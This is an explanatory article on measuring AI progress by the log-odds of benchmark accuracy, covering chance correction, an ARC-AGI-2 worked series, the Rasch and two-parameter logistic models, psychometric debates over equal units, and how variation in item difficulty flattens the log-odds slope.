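# Measuring AI progress by the log-odds of benchmark accuracy

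## Accuracy, odds and log-odds

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) largely through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, called *items*, that many models attempt. A model's *accuracy*, written p, is the share of a benchmark's items that it gets right. Accuracy works well for ranking models but less well for measuring how much one model improves on another, because the scale ends at 0 and 100%, and a ten-point gain in the middle may not represent the same progress as a ten-point gain near either end. A common remedy is to convert accuracy to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, and compare changes on that scale.

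Changes matter because people want to know how fast AI is improving and whether the pace has shifted. To study the second question, the research institute Epoch AI fitted several trend curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026). Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. "Reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

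Safety policy also depends on the scale chosen for progress, because some safety thresholds are defined by how fast progress is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published for AI that automates AI research, all three of which concern pace. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the rate of progress. OpenAI's is a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The paper proposes a common floor that would fit all three: a model that causes progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

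Percentage points are an awkward measure of progress because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Models that climb from 5% to 60% in one year can gain at most 40 points the next, however much they improve. Progress in points therefore has to slow down eventually on every benchmark, even if the models keep improving at a steady pace. Points can also understate progress near 0%, where a model may get a good deal better and still fail nearly every item.

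### From accuracy to log-odds

The *odds* of success are the ratio of successes to failures, p/(1 − p). A model with 80% accuracy gets four items right for each one it gets wrong, so its odds are 4. Odds have no upper limit, but they still squeeze everything below 50% into the range between 0 and 1. Taking the natural logarithm removes that lower limit too, and gives the *log-odds*, or *logit*:

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

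The log-odds are 0 at 50% accuracy, positive above it and negative below it. They are symmetric around 50%, so 90% accuracy gives +2.20 and 10% gives −2.20. The unit is also called a logit. A gain of 1 logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72 anywhere on the scale.

| Step in accuracy | Points gained | Odds | Log-odds | Logits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 0.05 to 0.11 | −2.94 to −2.20 | 0.75 |
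| 50% to 60% | 10 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 9 to 19 | 2.20 to 2.94 | 0.75 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 49 to 99 | 3.89 to 4.60 | 0.70 |

(The gains are calculated from unrounded log-odds.) The largest step in percentage points is the smallest in logits, and going from 98% to 99% adds more logits than going from 50% to 60%. This is because each halving of the error rate near the top of the scale adds roughly ln 2, or 0.69 logits. Going from 90% to 95% halves the error rate, and so does going from 98% to 99%.

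When accuracy p changes by a small amount, the log-odds change by about 1/(p(1 − p)) times that amount. A gain of one percentage point adds about 0.04 logits at 50% accuracy, 0.11 at 90%, 0.21 at 95% and 1 at 99%. The log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so those scores can't be usefully placed on the scale.

The *logistic function* runs the conversion backwards and turns log-odds x into accuracy:

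p = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Its graph is an S-shaped curve. Log-odds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 correspond to accuracies of 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so equal steps in log-odds add fewer and fewer percentage points. The mathematician Verhulst probably devised the function in 1838 to describe population growth, according to *The early origins of the logit model* (2004). Berkson (1944), in *Application of the logistic function to bio-assay*, used it for death rates at different concentrations of a drug, where converting the rates to log-odds turned his curve into a straight line. *Why logistic (sigmoid) ogive and not autocatalytic curve?* explains that he coined "logit" as a contraction of "logistic unit".

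Multiple-choice benchmarks need one more step, because a model that knows nothing still gets some items right. The *chance level*, c, is the accuracy expected from guessing, such as 25% with four options. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses at the rest. Its accuracy will then be p = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the usual *chance correction*:

k = (p − c)/(1 − c)

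With four options, the correction lowers an accuracy of 40% to 20% and an accuracy of 50% to 33%. It also raises the measured gain between those two scores from 0.41 to 0.69 logits. Epoch AI applied a version of this correction to WeirdML V2, setting scores below chance to zero and also allowing for items whose highest achievable score is below 100%.

### Measuring a rate

A *rate of progress*, on this scale, is the slope of log-odds against time. With two scores, p₁ at time t₁ and p₂ at a later time t₂, it is

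rate = (logit(p₂) − logit(p₁))/(t₂ − t₁)

Anterola and colleagues define their rate in the same way, as the change in a capability score divided by the time between two releases. Their score is a composite index of many benchmarks. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of April 2026, scored 161 on Anthropic's version of that index, against 145 for a predecessor released 134 days earlier. That is about 44 index points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline of 16, well short of the proposed fivefold threshold. When a score grows exponentially, they take its logarithm before computing the rate, so their definition already includes some choice of scale.

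With more than two models, analysts usually fit a straight line through all the scores and take its slope. They also have to decide which models to include. By default, Epoch AI includes only models that beat every earlier release, so the series tracks the best available score.

A constant rate in logits means that the odds grow by a constant factor each year. If the odds double each year, the rate is ln 2, or 0.69 logits a year. Starting from 50%, a line of models would reach 67% after one year, then 80%, 89% and 94%. The yearly gains shrink from 17 percentage points to 5, while the rate in logits stays constant. Starting from 3%, the same doubling gives 6%, 11%, 20% and 33%, which looks like acceleration when measured in percentage points.

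At twice this rate, the odds quadruple each year, because doubling a slope on a logarithmic scale squares the yearly factor. Anthropic uses the same arithmetic to explain its own threshold, which concerns effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods). If baseline progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, double the rate would multiply it by about 81.

### A worked series: ARC-AGI-2

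ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each item shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that links them and draw the missing grid for a new case. Guesses are almost never right, so raw accuracy needs no correction for chance. A perfect score also seems possible in principle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the benchmark's competition, states that at least two members of the public solved every task without special training.

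Chollet and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in May 2025, reported that the best score at the time was 3.0%. The news site 9to5Google reported 84.6% in February 2026. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, lists later scores in its *Results* table, including 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 95.0% for GPT-6 on 2 September (OpenAI's launch table has the same figure) and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November. The GPT-6.2 score is the highest in the ARC Prize table, which runs to 20 November.

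| Month | Best score | Log-odds | Points a month since the row above | Logits a month since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | −3.48 | | |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | 1.70 | 9.1 | 0.58 |
| July 2026 | 92.5% | 2.51 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| September 2026 | 95.0% | 2.94 | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| November 2026 | 95.8% | 3.13 | 0.4 | 0.09 |

Progress on ARC-AGI-2 slowed sharply after February 2026 and slowed again after September, whether measured in percentage points or logits. Whether it sped up between July and September depends on the scale. Compared with the previous five months, progress was about a fifth slower in points but about a third faster in logits. The logit pace rose because each point gained between 92.5% and 95.0% added 0.17 logits on average, compared with 0.10 between 84.6% and 92.5%.

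Converting percentage points to logits multiplies rates by different numbers in different parts of the series, so a statement such as "five times faster than trend" can be true on one scale and false on the other. Converting months to years does not cause this problem, because it multiplies every rate by the same number and leaves their ratios unchanged.

The series is too rough to support strong conclusions. Its intervals are whole calendar months, but this matters little. Using the exact dates where ARC Prize gives them changes the last two rates to 0.24 and 0.07 logits a month. The choice of starting point matters much more. ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% on 9 June. The 92.5% scored on 9 July was 3.3 points and 0.40 logits higher. Compared with that month, progress from July to September slowed on both scales, so the summer's apparent acceleration in logits disappears.

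The scores also come from different systems and reporters, and "best" can mean several things. In December 2025 ARC Prize reported that the top verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%, and that the top "refinement" system, which the company Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54%. The gap is 0.67 logits, more than the gain from July to September 2026. The best entry in that year's public competition reached 24% on a separate private set of tasks, with a tight computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. In a set of 120, one task accounts for 0.8 points, as much as the gain from September to November, and noise in scores this high is a separate problem.

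### Other comparisons

The ARC-AGI-2 series compares one benchmark in two periods. The advantage of this design is that the items stay the same. Its weakness is that scores are nearly always higher in the later period, so the comparison depends on how much a point counts at different score levels.

Comparing two benchmarks raises a further difficulty, because their items differ too. Between GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 in September, accuracy rose from 97.5% to 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 92.5% to 95.0% on its successor, ARC-AGI-2. The gain on ARC-AGI-2 was two and a half times as large in percentage points, but slightly smaller in logits (0.43, against 0.52 on ARC-AGI-1). Even if log-odds are the right scale within each benchmark, it doesn't follow that a logit on one set of puzzles equals a logit on another. Item response models, which estimate a model's ability from its results on items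 of differing difficulty, are one attempt to provide a common scale.

Other comparisons are between two groups of models on a single benchmark. Epoch AI, for example, fitted separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models on WeirdML V2 and found that one line for both predicted later scores best. The groups in such a comparison answer the same items but may have different accuracies. DeepSeek's Flash models went from 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at the end of July 2026 to 78.1% in mid-October, while OpenAI's best score went from 92.5% in July to 95.8% in November. DeepSeek improved more than eight times as fast as OpenAI in points per month, and about twice as fast in logits per month.

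Comparing groups sometimes avoids the problem. If two groups both climb from 60% to 80%, one in six months and the other in twelve, the first was twice as fast on average in points, in logits and on any other scale that rises with accuracy, because both covered the same range. The choice of scale matters when the ranges differ, as they do for the best score on one benchmark in two successive periods.

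## The argument for measuring progress in log-odds

The case for log-odds has four premises:

1. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so models cannot keep gaining points at a steady rate.
2. In a standard statistical model of tests, the log-odds of solving an item equal the solver's ability minus the item's difficulty.
3. A given gain in ability therefore adds the same number of logits at every level of accuracy.
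4. Accuracy often traces an S-shaped curve against time or the logarithm of training compute, and log-odds turn that curve into a straight line.

Accuracy cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, but this is only an argument against measuring progress in percentage points. Other conversions also remove these limits, including one based on the normal distribution, so the case for log-odds in particular depends on the other three premises.

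### The Rasch model

Georg Rasch, a Danish statistician, published the model in a 1960 book on intelligence and attainment tests, and restated it in *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (1961). He gave each person an ability parameter, A, and each item an easiness parameter, E, and took the chance of a correct answer to be

p = AE/(1 + AE)

The chance of a wrong answer is then 1/(1 + AE), so the odds of success are simply A × E. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With θ = ln A and b = −ln E,

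logit(p) = θ − b

Here θ is the solver's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both in logits. A solver whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Rasch studied people, but the solver can also be an AI model.

Suppose two AI models with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ attempt the same item. The gap between their log-odds is

(θ₁ − b) − (θ₂ − b) = θ₁ − θ₂

The difficulty cancels, so the gap in logits is the same on every item. The ratio of the two models' odds, or *odds ratio*, is e^(θ₁ − θ₂), and it is also the same on every item. The gap in percentage points is not:

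| | Model A (θ = 2.20) | Model B (θ = 1.10) | Gap in points | Gap in logits | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier item (b = 0) | 90% (odds 9) | 75% (odds 3) | 15 | 1.10 | 3 |
| Harder item (b = 2.20) | 50% (odds 1) | 25% (odds 1/3) | 25 | 1.10 | 3 |

If Model A is a later version of Model B, the same improvement in ability raised its accuracy from 75% to 90% on the easier item and from 25% to 50% on the harder one. The two gains are equal in log-odds. Moving from the easier item to the harder one also has the same effect on both models, dividing their odds by nine.

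Rasch valued this separation of solvers from items. He showed that analysts can estimate the items' parameters without knowing anyone's ability, because they can use each person's total number of correct answers instead. They can likewise estimate abilities without knowing the items' parameters. If Rasch's model holds for an AI benchmark, the total score contains all the information about ability that the individual answers do.

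The constant odds ratio applies to single items, and it carries over exactly to a benchmark's overall accuracy only if the items are equally hard. The items must also have the same *discrimination*, a, which is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. If discrimination varies, logit(p) = a(θ − b), and the odds ratio between two models becomes e^(a(θ₁ − θ₂)). The odds ratio of 3 in the table would become 9 on an item with a discrimination of 2.

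Items on real tests do vary in this way. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, examined how strongly success on each item correlated with the total score on five language tests taken by 3,805 people. Even without the top and bottom 5% of items, the correlations ran from about 0.31 to 0.67. Their spread was at least five times what sampling error would produce. The Rasch model was therefore only an approximation for those tests, and AI researchers have no reason to assume it is exact for theirs.

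### Success and failure on the same scale

Log-odds are symmetric around 50%, so scoring a benchmark by its error rate instead of its accuracy reverses the sign of every change but not its size.

Simple ratios lack this symmetry. When a model goes from 50% to 75%, its accuracy rises by a factor of 1.5 and its error rate falls by a factor of 2. The odds combine the two, since they rise by a factor of 1.5 × 2 = 3. In logarithms,

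logit(p) = ln p − ln(1 − p)

so a gain in logits is the sum of a part that comes from more successes (0.41 in this case) and a part that comes from fewer failures (0.69).

When accuracy p is near 0%, almost all of a gain in log-odds comes from the rise in accuracy, and the log-odds are approximately ln p. Going from 1% to 2%, for example, doubles accuracy but lowers the error rate only from 99% to 98%. Near 100%, almost all of the gain comes from the fall in errors, and the log-odds are approximately −ln(1 − p). Steady progress in log-odds therefore looks like exponential growth in accuracy when scores are very low and exponential decay in the error rate when they are very high.

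The log-odds is the sum of ln p and −ln(1 − p), and neither term would make a good scale by itself. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 100% adds 0.69 to ln p, the same as a rise from 1% to 2%. A rise from 0% to 50% adds 0.69 to −ln(1 − p), the same as a rise from 98% to 99%.

### S-curves and power laws

Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed amount to a model's ability. The log-odds of success then rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and accuracy follows an S-shaped logistic curve. If compute grows exponentially over time, its logarithm rises linearly with time, and so do the log-odds.

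The upper end of this curve agrees with an older finding about machine learning. Researchers often describe errors with a *power law*, in which the error rate is proportional to compute^(−α) for some constant α. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the error rate by the same percentage, which raises −ln(1 − p) by a constant amount. When accuracy is high, the log-odds are almost equal to −ln(1 − p), so a logistic curve and a power law are nearly the same there.

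Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, work this out for a slightly richer case. They modelled accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, as the product of two logistic curves. One depends on a compute term, x, which rises with the logarithm of compute, and the other on a data term, y, which rises with the logarithm of the number of training images. Both terms can also rise from year to year as algorithms improve. The link to power laws takes three steps:

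1. When x is large, 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is close to 1 − e^(−x).
2. The product of the two curves is then about (1 − e^(−x))(1 − e^(−y)), or roughly 1 − e^(−x) − e^(−y).
3. In any given year x is a constant plus α ln(compute), so e^(−x) is a constant times compute^(−α). The same holds for data, with its own exponent β.

The error rate is therefore approximately

1 − p ≈ k₁ × compute^(−α) + k₂ × data^(−β)

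where k₁ and k₂ shrink as algorithms improve. Earlier work on language models had described prediction loss with the same kind of sum, using model size in place of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated α at 0.154, which means that ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the compute part of the error.

This agreement is weaker support for log-odds than it may appear. Erdil and Besiroglu chose their formula partly because it was consistent with known scaling laws, so the match is not independent evidence. The approximation is also good only when accuracy is high. For a single logistic curve, it puts the error rate at 11% when the true rate is 10%, but at 67% when the true rate is 40%. And a sum of two power laws is not a power law. If researchers add compute without adding data, the part of the error that depends on data does not shrink, and the log-odds of accuracy level off.

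The same paper's main results divide each gain in accuracy between better algorithms, more compute and more data. To check how much the scale matters, Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the division in log-odds, which they call a "natural distance-measure" for numbers between 0 and 1. The share due to algorithms changed by at most 1.4 percentage points in any of eleven comparisons. But they were splitting up one gain at a time. The scale matters much more when comparing the sizes of gains made at different levels of accuracy, which is necessary for measuring a rate of progress.

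None of this explains why success should follow a logistic curve. Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes one mechanism for data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Each model draws n random numbers and each task draws m from the same distribution, and the model succeeds if its highest number exceeds the task's highest. The highest number overall is equally likely to be any of the n + m draws, so the chance of success is n/(n + m) and the odds are n/m. This is the Rasch model with A = n and E = 1/m.

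If m is proportional to a task's length, the model's log-odds should fall by 1 each time the natural logarithm of the length rises by 1. Hilton found slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for fourteen AI models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These are fairly close to the predicted slope of 1, but the odds ratio between two models is constant only if their slopes are equal. The slope was 0.80 for Claude 3 Opus and 1.01 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's odds advantage over Claude 3 Opus shrinks by a factor of about 1.6 with every tenfold increase in task length.

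Hilton was responding to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had suggested a different mechanism, in which a long task is a series of short ones and the model must complete them all. That produces a slightly different curve, and Hilton judged that the two explain the data about equally well. An S-shaped pattern is therefore compatible with log-odds, but also with other explanations.

### Whether equal logits mean equal ability

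If a line of models gained exactly 1 logit a year, that would not show that its ability was growing by equal amounts. An analyst can stretch the ability scale, change the response curve to match, and predict the same chance of success on every item.

Rasch's own parameter A is a scale of this kind, since A = e^θ. As θ rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, A rises from 1 to 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. Steady progress in θ is therefore accelerating progress in A, and no set of answers can show which scale is correct. Ord made a similar point in his reply to Hilton, comparing a contest to drawing a raffle ticket from a hat. Each player's odds depend on how many tickets they put in, and Ord argued that the number of tickets is the natural measure of ability. By that measure, steady progress on a logarithmic scale is exponential progress in ability.

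Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities, have argued about this for decades. Lord (1975), in *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, stretched the usual scale to remove a correlation between the difficulty and the discrimination of test items. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, reproduces his formula:

ω = −0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³

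Three equal steps in θ, from −1 to 0, 0 to 1 and 1 to 2, have lengths of 0.97, 1.42 and 2.05 in ω. Steady progress in θ is therefore accelerating progress in ω, with the third step more than twice as long as the first. Lord saw "no firm basis" for preferring either scale.

Birnbaum had already pointed out that the choice of curve is partly a matter of definition. With a single item, any increasing curve will do, because the curve defines what the ability numbers mean. Data can contradict the choice only once there is a second item, because the first has already fixed everyone's ability. The simplest use of log-odds assumes that all the items in a benchmark are equally hard and discriminate equally well, which means they share one curve and behave like a single item. This assumption makes accuracy easy to convert into ability, but it also makes the logistic curve impossible to test on that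 benchmark.

#### Using difficulty as a ruler

Defenders of equal units can answer with *conjoint measurement*, a theory of how to construct units from the way two factors combine. Length has units partly because people can lay two rods end to end and compare them with a third. People can't combine abilities this way, but conjoint measurement can use changes in difficulty to measure differences in ability. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) explains how the Rasch model fits this theory.

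Suppose three AI models have abilities of 0, 1 and 2 logits, and two items have difficulties of 0 and 1 logits. The weakest model has a 50% chance of answering the easier item correctly, and the middle model has the same chance on the harder item. The middle model has a 73% chance on the easier item, as does the strongest model on the harder one. The two steps in ability, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, are equal in the sense that each makes up for the switch to the harder item.

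This argument depends on which probabilities match, and would work the same way with a different response curve. But it requires that the same steps be equal for every other pair of items.

Wright (1988), in *Rasch Model derived from Campbell Concatenation*, offers a construction closer to laying rods end to end. Suppose one solver has an ability of 1 and another has an ability of 2. The weaker solver attempts each item of difficulty b together with a second item of difficulty 0, and we count only the cases in which it gets both right or both wrong. Its odds of getting both right are then e^(1 − b) × e^(1 − 0) = e^(2 − b), the same as the stronger solver's odds on the first item alone.

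Ballou accepts that this answers the objection from stretched scales. Stretching a scale keeps solvers in the same order but no longer shows when two steps between solvers each offset the same switch from one item to another. If such steps must remain equal distances, only the scale's zero point and unit can change.

However, Ballou argues that a different kind of information could justify a different scale. He imagines a firm that rotates thirty workers among thirty machines and records the output of each pairing. A measurement theorist uses the conjoint method to scale the workers' productivity. An engineer then times the work and finds that output is proportional to the share of time the worker is working multiplied by the share of time the machine is running. The engineer proposes the worker's share of time as the measure of productivity, and the theorist's measure is the logarithm of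 that share. Both scales have equal units, but they measure different properties, and the firm has to decide which property it cares about. Logits and Rasch's A are related in the same way.

#### Whether real tests meet the conditions

The Rasch model gives a test equal units only if the answers follow the pattern the model requires. Perline and colleagues tested for this pattern in two sets of data. One came from the intelligence tests of 1,094 Danish army recruits, which Rasch had used himself. In the other, nine facts about American prisoners, such as their employment and previous convictions, served as "items" measuring their ability to complete parole.

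One test is to look for sets of comparisons that no additive scale could produce. In the stricter form of this test, the recruits' data failed 11% of the possible checks and the parole data failed 24%. Perline and colleagues judged that the model held well for the recruits, although failure rates were between 0.2% and 2.6% in the earlier study of loudness they used as a baseline.

The parole data also show that a good overall fit can hide violations of the Rasch model. The overall fit statistic was 0.91, close to the expected value of 1, but six of the nine items changed in relative difficulty between low-scoring and high-scoring groups, which the model does not allow. The Rasch estimates of ability still had a correlation of 0.997 with estimates from a program that searched for the best additive scale. This is weak evidence of equal units, because two scales that put people in the same order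 will usually correlate strongly even if one is somewhat stretched in places.

Ballou adds that each person answers too few questions for these tests to detect many failures. Test makers who use the Rasch model also discard items that don't fit it, so a good fit is partly a result of that selection.

Ballou's other objection would apply even if the Rasch model fit the data perfectly. Under the model, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes the same gain in ability on a very hard item as on a very easy one. Ballou asked 108 staff and students at a school of education to compare two pupils who could each answer two questions out of seven. One pupil's questions were basic arithmetic, while the other's included algebra and solid geometry. He asked which pupil would have to learn more mathematics to answer all seven. Only 15 people said the amounts were equal, as the Rasch model implies.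 Another 47 chose the pupil with the harder questions, 13 chose the other pupil, and 33 said the question had no determinate answer. The survey was informal, and Ballou suspects that some people were thinking of study time. But that is a reasonable way to interpret the question, and the logit scale does not measure study time.

The choice of scale had a large effect on comparisons of growth in school data. Ballou took mathematics scores for 98,760 pupils in one American state and stretched the scale so that the typical pupil gained the same amount every year. The stretched scale was only modestly curved. On the original scale, a pupil needed 0.95 times as much growth to stay at the 90th percentile between second and third grade as to stay at the 10th. On the stretched scale, the ratio was 7.9. Comparisons between rates of AI progress are also ratios of growth.

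#### The unit as a convention

Some psychometricians deny that there is a correct scale. Ballou quotes Rebecca Zwick, who argued that claims about equal units of something unobservable are untestable and therefore meaningless, and Wendy Yen, who concluded that test users can only pick the best scale for a given purpose. On this view, log-odds are a good choice of unit if they turn a curved trend into a straight line that keeps predicting new results, whether or not equal steps in log-odds represent equal steps in ability.

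This version of the argument is probably the most defensible, because later scores can test it. Epoch AI ran this type of test when it compared trend curves by how well they predicted later results. But if log-odds are only a convention, an analyst can say that the log-odds are rising twice as fast as before, not that ability is. And if a straight trend bends, the analyst cannot tell from the convention whether progress changed or the scale stopped being suitable.

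Linking the logit to an outside quantity could give it more meaning. For example, if accuracy follows an S-curve in log compute, each logit corresponds to a fixed multiple of compute. On Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate, adding 1 logit to the compute term takes about 660 times as much compute, although their confidence interval for α implies a range from about 80 to 600,000 times. Ballou discusses a similar proposal to value test scores by their relationship with later education or earnings, but different outcomes imply different scales. Likewise, a benchmark's trend could be straight against log compute but curved against time or research spending.

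### Is 93% twice as good as 87%?

In an informal version of the argument, a model with 93% accuracy is about twice as good as one with 87%, because its odds of answering correctly are 13.3 instead of 6.7. The Rasch model alone doesn't justify this claim. The gain is 0.69 logits, but the zero point of the ability scale is arbitrary, so a difference in logits doesn't show how many times as good one model is as another. "Twice as good" only makes sense if the odds, or Rasch's A, are the right measure of how good a model is.

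It also depends on a scaling constant. Many psychometricians write the model as logit(p) = 1.7(θ − b) because this makes the logistic curve nearly match the normal one. With that constant, the same two scores imply that e^θ is only about 1.5 times as large, even though both versions predict the same answers. The items must also be equally hard, or the ratio of the overall odds will differ from the ratio on individual items.

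Counting errors avoids these problems. The first model gets 7 items in 100 wrong and the second gets 13 wrong, so the first makes roughly half as many mistakes on that benchmark, regardless of which scale is right for measuring ability.

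## The assumption that all questions are equally hard

The simplest use of log-odds treats a whole benchmark as a single item. Suppose a model of ability θ solves item j with probability

p_j = σ(a_j(θ − b_j))

where σ is the logistic function, b_j is the item's difficulty and a_j is its discrimination. This is the *two-parameter logistic model*, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses to relate the ability of AI agents to the difficulty of items. The assumption is that every item has the same difficulty, b, and the same discrimination, a. All the p_j are then the same number, and so is their average, the expected accuracy P. Therefore

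logit(P) = a(θ − b)

The log-odds of accuracy are a linear function of ability, with slope a. If ability grows twice as fast in one year as in the year before, the log-odds do too. The analyst can compare the two rates without knowing a or b, because a multiplies both rates equally and b cancels when one log-odds value is subtracted from another.

Even if all items are equally difficult, the log-odds of accuracy may not rise linearly with ability, because items can also differ in discrimination. Suppose half of a set of equally difficult items have a discrimination of 0.5 and half have a discrimination of 2. The slope of log-odds against ability is 1.25 at 50% accuracy but only 0.47 at 94%, because at 94% the models solve nearly all the high-discrimination items and most of the remaining errors are on the others. In the rest of this discussion, discrimination is the same for every item and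 only difficulty varies.

Some sets of questions are almost equally hard. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes questions that are nearly homogeneous in both difficulty and discrimination when it analyses why modelling individual questions did not always beat conventional scaling fits. Averaging over nearly interchangeable questions loses little information.

### The logit of an average

When difficulty varies, accuracy is an average of logistic curves, each centred on a different item's difficulty:

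P = (1/n) Σ σ(a(θ − b_j))

An average of logistic curves is not, in general, a logistic curve. The two models and two items in the earlier Rasch example show the effect. Suppose the two items make up a whole benchmark:

| | Easier item | Harder item | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Gap in points | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| Gap in logits | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
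| Odds ratio | 3 | 3 | 2.33 |

The gap in percentage points on the whole benchmark is the average of the gaps on the two items. The gap in logits is the same on both items but smaller on the whole benchmark, because the logit of the average accuracy is not the average of the items' logits.

Medical statisticians call a measure *collapsible* if the effect across all participants equals the average of the effects within separate groups (*Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*). Differences in proportions have this property because averaging is linear, but odds ratios generally don't.

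An analyst could avoid the problem by converting each item's success rate to log-odds before averaging, which would give the correct gap of 1.10. But this requires many runs on every item, and it fails when a model always or never solves an item, because the log-odds are then infinite. It also can't be applied to most published results, which include only an overall accuracy.

### A formula for the slope

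How much the log-odds of accuracy rise with ability depends on how much the chances of success vary between items. The derivation has four steps:

1. On a single item, the logistic curve rises at the rate dp_j/dθ = a p_j(1 − p_j).
2. Averaging over items gives dP/dθ = a × mean[p_j(1 − p_j)] = a[P − mean(p_j²)].
3. The variance of the p_j across items is Var(p_j) = mean(p_j²) − P², so dP/dθ = a[P(1 − P) − Var(p_j)].
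4. A small change in P changes logit(P) by 1/(P(1 − P)) times as much. Multiplying the two rates gives the result.

d logit(P)/dθ = a[1 − Var(p_j)/(P(1 − P))]

The coefficient a is the slope on any single item. P(1 − P) is the variance of one right-or-wrong outcome when someone picks an item at random and the model attempts it once. Var(p_j) is the part of that variance that comes from differences between items, so the ratio is their share of the total. The rest comes from luck on each attempt. The share lies between 0 and 1, so the slope lies between 0 and a.

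If all items are equally hard, Var(p_j) is zero and the slope is a. If the model is certain to solve some items and fail the others, the two variances are equal and the slope is zero. In that case, a slightly better model would get the same items right. Accuracy improves mainly on items the model solves some of the time, and a benchmark of varied difficulty has fewer of these at any one level of ability.

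Model B's chances of success in the table above are 75% and 25%. Each is 0.25 from the average, so Var(p_j) is 0.25² = 0.0625. P(1 − P) is 0.25, so the bracket that multiplies a in the formula is 1 − 0.0625/0.25 = 0.75. For Model A, the variance is 0.04 and P(1 − P) is 0.21, which gives a multiplier of 0.81. The measured gap of 0.85 logits is 0.77 times the true gap of 1.10, and 0.77 falls between the two multipliers, as expected.

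Accuracy alone does not determine the multiplier. A model with a 99% chance of answering one of the two items correctly and a 1% chance on the other would also score 50%, but its multiplier would be 0.04.

The derivation uses the logistic model only in its first step, which requires the log-odds of every item to rise at the same rate, a. It doesn't require the same items to be hard for different families of models.

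### Estimating the variance from repeated runs

Estimating Var(p_j) requires repeated runs on each item, to separate differences in difficulty from luck. A single run per item gives no information about Var(p_j), because every result is 0 or 1 and the variance of the results is P(1 − P) however much the items differ in difficulty. An analyst who used that variance as Var(p_j) in the formula would get a slope of zero.

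Suppose a model attempts each item T times and solves item j in a share f_j of its attempts. These shares vary for two reasons, because the items differ and because T attempts are only a sample. Their variance, V, therefore overstates Var(p_j), and the correction has two parts. The analyst first estimates the variance within items, W, by averaging f_j(1 − f_j) × T/(T − 1) over all items. The estimate of Var(p_j) is then

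V − W/T

If V comes from the usual sample formula and the n items are the entire benchmark, a further small adjustment by a factor of (n − 1)/n applies. W estimates the average of p_j(1 − p_j), so the multiplier in the slope formula can be computed directly as W/(P(1 − P)).

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports most of the necessary numbers. GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, were run 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that tests reasoning, calculation and tool use. GPT-5's accuracy was 62.3% on the 53 questions in the easiest level, and the reported variances imply that W was about 0.054. P(1 − P) was 0.235, so the multiplier was about 0.23. GPT-4o's accuracy was 22.7%, and the same calculation gives a multiplier of about 0.45. If a is the same for both models, the same small gain in ability would raise the log-odds of accuracy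 roughly half as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o.

These figures are rough because they come from only 53 questions and the formula attributes all variation between runs to the logistic curve. Mustahsan and colleagues also counted timeouts as wrong answers. If timeouts occur at random, regardless of ability, the formula overstates the slope.

They also reported the between-item share of the variance directly, as the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC). The multiplier is about 1 minus the ICC. They treat a high ICC as a sign of a reliable evaluation, since a model that solves the same questions on every run will get a similar score each time. The same consistency also makes the log-odds line flatter.

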